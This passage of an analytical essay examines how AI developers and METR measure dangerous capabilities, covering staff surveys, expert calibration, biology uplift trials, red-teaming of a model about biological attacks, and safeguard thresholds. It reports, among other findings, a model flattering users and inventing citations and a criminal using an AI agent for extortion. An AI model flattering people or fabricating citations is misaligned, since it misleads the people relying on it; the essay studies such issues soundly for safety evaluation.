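Mowshowitz thinks the 50% cutoff was too high and that a 10% chance is enough to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The right cutoff depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly treating a model as safe is r times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a developer should add them once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). A 50% cutoff is correct only if the two mistakes are equally bad, while Mowshowitz's 10% is correct if a missed danger is nine times as bad. METR suggested adding an answer such as "very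 unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. A 1% cutoff would make sense if a missed danger were 99 times as bad.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Finer answers are useful only if people can give them accurately, and METR's own experiments had made that doubtful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

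The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. These were experienced people judging their own recent work, which should be easier than judging what a model could do after three months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially sceptical that Anthropic's staff could estimate the effect of such improvements for a model they had not used for long.

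The developers in the trial overrated the AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought, and the company's conclusion was better supported than it looked. But a person can overrate the time a tool saves and still underrate what it could do with better scaffolding, so an AI company can't tell from the trial whether to adjust its survey results up or down.

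METR has since found signs that AI does speed developers up, although this newer evidence is weaker. Its second trial, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

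METR believes the true saving was larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. As models improve, it becomes harder to run the experiment needed to check whether people's impressions of them are right.

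In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they finish their tasks with AI and, separately, how much more valuable AI makes their total output. People tend to confuse the two, but a large gain in speed can add little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the display hardly matters. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

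Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven employees' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

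In the survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff had corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work where AI helps less. If the first explanation is right, people judge AI more accurately once they learn how wrong such judgements have been.

### What experts see that tests leave out

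Anthropic preferred its staff's experience to another set of tasks because it thought that measuring AI's real effect on its research could be cheaper than building a new evaluation, and eventually more accurate. Researchers see how the model handles vague requests, changes of plan and choices between projects during their normal work, whereas a test has a clear instruction and a result that a program can score.

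According to the 16 respondents, Opus 4.6 lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, overlooked the consequences of a change when no automatic test covered them, had trouble revising a plan when it got new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. They also said it could not manage its own work for a week when tasks were ambiguous in ordinary ways, or weigh the organisation's priorities against each other.

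These descriptions are better evidence than the vote. If a junior researcher has to revise plans and the model reliably can't, then the model can't replace a junior researcher, whatever probability people assign to that. A failed test supports the same rule-out argument, but here the evidence comes from real work. Other people can also check it by reading the transcript or giving the model a similar job.

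An expert's judgement that a model falls short has the same weak point as a failed test, because better elicitation might remove the shortcoming. Several respondents thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job but was limited by its tools and its grasp of context. With some help, it sometimes finished in less than a day what would take a junior researcher a week. The respondents expected the remaining problems to take significant effort to solve. An experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the model's best speed-up on one automated test, so the judgement depended heavily on this estimate of effort, which was the part staff were least able to check.

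Biology has relied on expert judgement for longer, through red-teaming. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic assembled more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. They questioned the model about every stage of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to spreading it. They generally found it useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but not consistently able to offer new biological insight. It also flattered its users, invented citations, was overconfident and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

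None of the automatic biology tests that Anthropic reported would have shown that last weakness so directly, and it may be decisive for a weapons programme. A team that can't tell which of 50 ideas is worth trying gains little from 50 more, though a specialist who can tell may gain a good deal. The finding therefore supports different conclusions about different users.

Red-teaming can also distinguish between models. In earlier three-day exercises with Deloitte consultancy staff who had biosecurity experience, Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a known biological weapon, but it still made critical errors. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a smaller improvement in the same exercises, not enough to increase harm significantly. Anthropic placed the two models under different levels of protection.

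However, the published results of such exercises are brief. Anthropic gives the overall verdict of the Opus 4.6 specialists but no probabilities and does not say how many disagreed, so readers cannot judge how sure the specialists were. It then combined their findings with a quantitative risk model to conclude that the help to attackers was below its threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also spent a week testing whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas, but Anthropic's account omits the centre's findings.

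### Making judgement checkable

Risk analysts in other fields have faced this problem for decades, because nobody can run repeated trials of a reactor accident or a volcanic eruption. They use methods called structured expert elicitation. The first requirement is a precise question with a numerical answer, such as "What is the probability that this model, with the best tools available by May, could complete 90% of the projects we gave junior researchers last year?" Words like "unlikely" are too imprecise, because people use them for very different probabilities.

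The next step is to find out which experts give reliable estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, often called the classical model. Experts answer the question of interest along with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If a well-calibrated expert does this for 20 quantities, about one true value should fall below the range, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above it.

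Suppose that Expert A's results are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and Expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half of the true values fell outside B's ranges, which were far too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from the statistic

2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected),

which the method compares with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistic is 0.22 for A and 20.4 for B, and the scores are about 0.97 and 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow, and so how informative, the expert's ranges are. B's ranges might be three times as informative as A's, but B would still have almost no weight in the combined answer. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight at all.

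A survey like Anthropic's could use calibration questions about how the model would perform on 20 internal projects it has not yet attempted. Staff would give their ranges, and the company would then run the model on those projects before combining the staff's answers to the question about replacing a researcher. This would take a few weeks and some computing time.

There is fairly good evidence that weighting experts by performance helps. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies, setting the weights with most of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. But the advantage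 came from narrower ranges. The weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average, which is a drawback for safety decisions, where it is better to have a wide range that contains the true value than a narrow one that misses it.

A panel also needs independence more than size. Colleagues use the same tools, hear the same conversations and work for a company that wants to release the model, so they tend to err in the same direction. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 answers is only as good as averaging 1.9 independent ones, and averaging 160 is no better than averaging two. Including outsiders lowers the correlation. METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, whose view of AI's benefits may be less biased than that of the individuals using it. Panel members should answer before discussing the question, or the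 first confident speaker will influence everyone.

Finally, experts can make forecasts that someone scores later. In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began running tournaments to forecast world events. Brief training in probability, working in teams and giving extra weight to people with good records each made the forecasts more accurate. AI has been harder to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. At a doubling every four months, 12 hours in February would become about 68 hours by December.

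Biologists have made a similar mistake. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had apparently already matched one.

Both forecasts underestimated AI, which is the more dangerous error, whereas the developers in METR's trial overrated the AI they were using, so no single correction would fix both kinds of error. Because Cotra gave numbers, the mistake was obvious within weeks. Nobody could have found such a mistake in a survey whose respondents had only said "below 50%", since almost any outcome would have been compatible with that answer.

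Even a good record on calibration questions may not carry over to the next model. Staff who learned to predict Opus 4.6 may misjudge a model trained differently, whereas a volcanologist's experience of past eruptions stays relevant for decades. Staff therefore need new calibration questions for each generation of models. Those questions also work only while the experts can tell good work from bad, and in theoretical physics GPT-6 Astra has already corrected the specialists who set its test.

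### Did the next survey do better?

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6, was more open in some respects. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the company asked 18 people much the same question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it clarified the question, but it published them. It also added a section of examples where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers, which readers can assess for themselves. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people for its productivity estimate, whereas its surveys for the two previous Opus models each had fewer than 20 respondents.

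The question about replacement still had a small sample and a 50% cutoff. The answers were similar to the earlier ones, although Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6 on other measures. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had thought that Opus 4.6 could already do the job or probably would within three months. For Mythos Preview, five of 18 thought that it already could or had an even chance. Staff may have raised their standard for the job as the models improved, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference. Either way, the count did not reflect one of the largest advances of the year, so it could not have shown how close either model was to the threshold.

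## Can trials with people and results in actual use measure danger directly?

Anthropic's surveys asked staff to guess how much a model helped them. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much AI helps by giving it to some people and not others, usually at random, and comparing what the two groups achieve.

Trials with people come closest to measuring what safety policies are about. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, and a trial estimates that kind of difference. A trial also reflects everything between a good answer and a result, such as whether a novice knows what to ask, notices a wrong reply or can keep bacteria out of a cell culture. A model that gets full marks on every written test may still make no difference in a laboratory, so a trial can be informative after the tests are saturated.

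Standards for such trials are recent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

In the simplest trials, participants write a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no uplift trial for any of the other six developers it covered.

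Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, so in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put 153 novices in a real laboratory. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call the trial the largest and longest of its kind.

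The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

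*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar comparison for work done entirely on a computer. The results were very different:

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Laboratory: cell culture completed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
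| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |

Across all the computer tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices with AI beat the human experts' average of 22.1%.

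Novices can pass on a model's answer to a written question without understanding it, but laboratory work gives them many chances to go wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like.

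AI did help people get further. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group finished the cell culture about six days sooner. People with more training might turn such partial help into success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The result for novices is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would help a biology graduate.

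### How much does a null result rule out?

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The difference in percentage points is more informative. By a standard approximation, the interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. An essay by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026) gives a 15-point gain as an example of a result that would matter for policy. The trial makes a gain that large very unlikely for the models of mid-2025. But a 7-point gain would double the share of novices who succeed, adding about 70 successes for every thousand people who try.

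Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group.

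Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

Small groups make Anthropic's own trials hard to interpret too. In the virology protocol trial, for example, graders count critical failures out of 18. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives averages of 5.6 failures for people who used Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, but chance could easily produce that one-failure difference. If each group had nine people and individual results had a standard deviation of three failures, the standard error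 of the difference between two groups would be about 1.4 failures.

Mythos Preview's average also fell between Anthropic's original threshold of 4.5 and the later one of 1.8, so the trial could still rule out the dangerous capability only under the later one. Anthropic's reason for the change was that mistakes matter more in laboratory work than in writing, and Active Site's results give this some support. Nobody in the protocol trial produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on planning a biological catastrophe, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.

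Recruiting larger groups takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that over 7,000 people were invited to help test an unreleased model, which yielded 527 usable teams of non-specialists. The teams covered four threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and three experimental conditions, so an even split would put only about 44 teams in each condition for each threat.

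Participants know whether they have AI, which can bias the results of even a large trial. After CORE-Bench was saturated, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. With AI, they finished faster and recovered better when they got stuck. But all five were coauthors of the study, and may have tried harder in one condition without meaning to.

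### What trials leave out

No ethics board would let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers substitute something harmless. In Active Site's trial, participants produced an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for green fluorescent protein. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than in real work.

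All this made the trial easier than a real attack, but other rules made it harder. Participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker could do all three. It is also unclear how the substitutions affected the gap between the groups. AI may help most with planning a whole project or with finding equipment and suppliers, and the trial left out that work.

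The pass mark for a substitute task is partly a choice. Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the last session, because they could supply only a little of the DNA participants needed. They made the change before they knew which results came from which group, so it could not have favoured either, but it may have affected how many people succeeded.

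A trial also measures the model and its user together. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. METR's essay warns that trials may underestimate what the same model can do later, once users have more practice and other companies have built tools around it. If novices elicit a model's abilities poorly, a low result is weaker evidence that the model lacks those abilities, as it is when researchers elicit them poorly in other tests.

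The most severe biological threats are the hardest to study this way. A trial of whether a model could replace leading specialists would need teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also hard to define for something nobody has made before. METR's essay calls for pilot studies to begin now.

### Results about older models

METR most recently estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a trial takes nine months from first session to published result, the models tested will be 2.5 doublings old, and new models will handle tasks nearly six times as long. The Center for Global Development notes that randomised trials can take two years or longer, by which time the model tested may no longer be available. Over two years, task length would double 6.7 times, a roughly hundredfold increase.

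Active Site published its results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A team of four had worked on the project for more than a year. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

These doublings apply to software tasks, and AI's usefulness to novices in a laboratory may grow more slowly, because models can't supply manual skill. Even so, a trial that finds little benefit becomes less reassuring with each new model release. If a trial finds a large benefit, the warning remains valid, because later models are presumably at least as helpful.

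One remedy is to run trials regularly. METR's essay proposes running one every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. If each trial takes three months from first session to result, the latest findings would always describe models that are three to nine months old. Just before each new result, they would be up to 2.5 doublings behind. The essay considers this delay acceptable only where a company can reverse its decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

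METR's essay also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. A standing pool of screened volunteers would shorten recruitment, although each person could be a novice only once. If results took three months, they would be less than one doubling time old. They would also be less precise, because a trial with 150 participants a year, spread over ten models, would have only 15 people per model. Researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by comparing several models with the same internet-only group.

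Adding newer models partway through a trial is easy but makes the result harder to interpret. Active Site gave its AI group GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only days before the end. The outcome therefore mostly reflects older models, and the trial could not show how much either new model helped. Assigning new participants to the newest model and analysing their results separately would avoid this problem.

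Money is a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing another model would have added little to it. According to METR's essay, skilled staff are scarcer than money.

### Measuring research where it happens

For the threshold on automated AI research, an AI company can observe the real task, because that task is its own researchers' ordinary work. METR examined that work directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Weapons trials need a substitute task, since nobody can ethically watch novices build a weapon.

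METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

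METR estimated that progress in October 2026 was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a year at the new pace would bring as much progress as about 16 months to three years at the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and thought AI accounted for most of it. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not looking to confirm their own view.

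The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index is an indirect measure because it comes from benchmarks. It depends on tasks that are easy to check, and equal increases in the index may not represent equal progress. METR also said that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

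Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. There was also no control group, since Anthropic can't run a second copy of itself without AI.

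Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important numbers in AI safety. A second reviewer with the same access could check the analysis without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

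METR's access did expose one disagreement. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, though it was less confident than before because its task-based tests were becoming saturated (Benzinga, 2026). METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

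### Which tasks do people hand over?

OpenAI publishes figures on how its own researchers use AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Because the tasks come from people's jobs, evaluators don't have to invent them, and researchers will keep bringing harder ones. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the two figures for each month gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are rough because each rests on two points, but they imply that the horizon in actual use doubled about every five months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on its own tasks in February was 12 hours. Its doubling time was 3.6 months, which is faster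 than the rate in actual use but within a factor of two.

Some of the increase may come from a change in the tasks rather than better models. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose that agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

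Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for this to matter. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved starting one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who trust an agent may give it harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides an improvement. OpenAI could separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks by running its March and October models on the same sample of real tasks, or by reporting the trend for each kind of work.

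Spending shows how much researchers value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But heavy use doesn't show who makes the important contributions. Researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Such accounts are subjective, but they could reveal a change that wouldn't show up in a success rate.

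### What discoveries and attacks prove

The clearest evidence of a capability is a model using it on a problem that nobody designed as a test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a new attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key with 128 bits of strength would take about 2⁶⁴ operations to break instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported.

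A result like this establishes that the model has the capability. There is no doubt about whether the test was realistic or the model had memorised the answer, and other cryptographers can check the attack. The result also sets a lower bound, because a model that has found one such weakness can do at least that much with similar help. But it gives no upper bound and no success rate, since the same success could be reported after two attempts or a thousand. Because a researcher worked with the model, the attack is also little evidence of what someone without that expertise could have done.

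Discoveries can come too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, more than three months before the public learned that it could do this. No one was using HAWK yet, so the delay did little harm. If criminals had been the first to find a similar weakness in a system already in use, the public might have learned of such an ability only from the damage.

Counting discoveries could give an earlier signal than waiting for a famous one. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in how fast people and models were making discoveries. The discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had six reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. The acceleration in mathematics was weaker and harder to measure.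 METR found no clear change across seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient.

These counts depend on effort and openness as well as ability. Companies have spent heavily on looking for security flaws, so a steep rise could come partly from more searching, not only from better models. A public count that rises slowly or stays flat can't rule out a capability, because AI developers may keep improvements to their own algorithms secret even as progress inside the companies accelerates.

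A large count of vulnerabilities also doesn't mean a large amount of harm. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Defenders may have fixed many flaws in time, or attackers may not have caught up, since exploitation often happens months or years after a flaw becomes public.

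Real attacks provide evidence about harm itself, but they have no comparison group. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations. The criminal probably could not have done this without the agent, but nobody can test that. Attacks can also go undetected, and when victims or investigators do detect one, they may not be able to tell whether the attacker had a model's help.

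## What can be decided when no measurement settles the matter?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, even when tests, surveys and trials leave real doubt about what it can do. How much doubt they can accept depends on the downsides of the step they are considering.

Suppose a safeguard costs C, and a dangerous model released without it would cause an expected loss of L. The safeguard cuts that loss by a fraction r. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguard saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth having when

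p > C / (rL)

With L = 1,000 and r = 0.5, a safeguard that costs 1 is worth having if p is above 0.2%. One that costs 100 needs a p above 20%, and one that costs more than 500 isn't worth having even if the model is certainly dangerous.

Saturation affects some of these decisions more than others. In an earlier example, an evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous. If the model failed a test, the estimate fell to 0.4%, and if it passed, the estimate rose to 18%. The safeguard that costs 1 is worth having above 0.2%, and the one that costs 100 only above 20%, so neither result changes either decision. But a safeguard that costs 50 is worth having only above 10%, so the test result would determine whether to use it. Once nearly every model passes, a pass leaves the estimate at about 10% and no longer settles that decision.

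L and r are guesses too. If L is 100 instead of 1,000, the cheapest safeguard is worth having only if the probability is at least 2%, and the one that costs 100 is never worth having. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release a model. Halting a release should prevent more harm than a filter would, and so be justified at a lower probability, but only if attackers can't switch to a competitor's model.

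### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

Very weak evidence can justify safeguards that impose little burden, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted some on that basis. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold.

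The protections include classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than a day to copy a terabyte.

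The classifiers used in these protections sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic designed the protections only against attackers without a state's resources, and against methods that reliably extract long sequences of instructions rather than single facts. It could remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Even with these precautions in place, Anthropic still needed measurements to rule out the need for the next tier of protection.

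OpenAI reasoned similarly about cyberattacks in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), which covers the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Roughly, a "High" model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. OpenAI had found that past attacks of this severity all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or avoid notice. It set a threshold on one test for each skill.

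Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for the capability but not sufficient, partly because its simulated networks have no active defenders. It therefore said it could not rule the capability out, and applied the safeguards. This rule still works when tests are saturated, because a pass leads to more protection without anyone having to decide whether it proves danger.

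The rule can still put similar models in different categories. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the standard for consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, larger than the gap itself. The two models also did equally well on capture-the-flag challenges. If the difference in consistency was mostly luck, either the new model had safeguards it didn't need or the old one lacked safeguards it did need. Unneeded safeguards do little harm, but the risk of leaving out needed ones is a reason to apply safeguards somewhat below the threshold as well.

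### A weak case to everyone else

A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a dangerous capability protects its own model, but gives other companies and governments little reason to follow. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a given capability would trigger a given set of safeguards. Anthropic expected that crossing a threshold would also produce evidence it could use to persuade others to act.

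In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't argue strongly from those results that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had not settled the matter. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said its own uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry.

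The arithmetic above helps to explain why. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A company whose safeguards cost 1 should adopt them. A government considering a rule that costs 100 would need the chance to be 20%, so it can reasonably decline on the same evidence. Reluctant governments may also dispute L or give more weight to economic growth. Anthropic thought they were doing the latter.

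The same problem was about to affect Anthropic, because its higher tiers called for far more expensive protection. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged that it is not currently possible. Under the old burden of proof, a company that could no longer show its models were below the next threshold would have to adopt such measures or stop, even if its evidence justified only the cheapest precautions. The alternative was to keep declaring its models below the threshold on increasingly weak evidence.

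Signs of that second outcome appeared in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic dropped that threshold two weeks later.

### From thresholds to arguments

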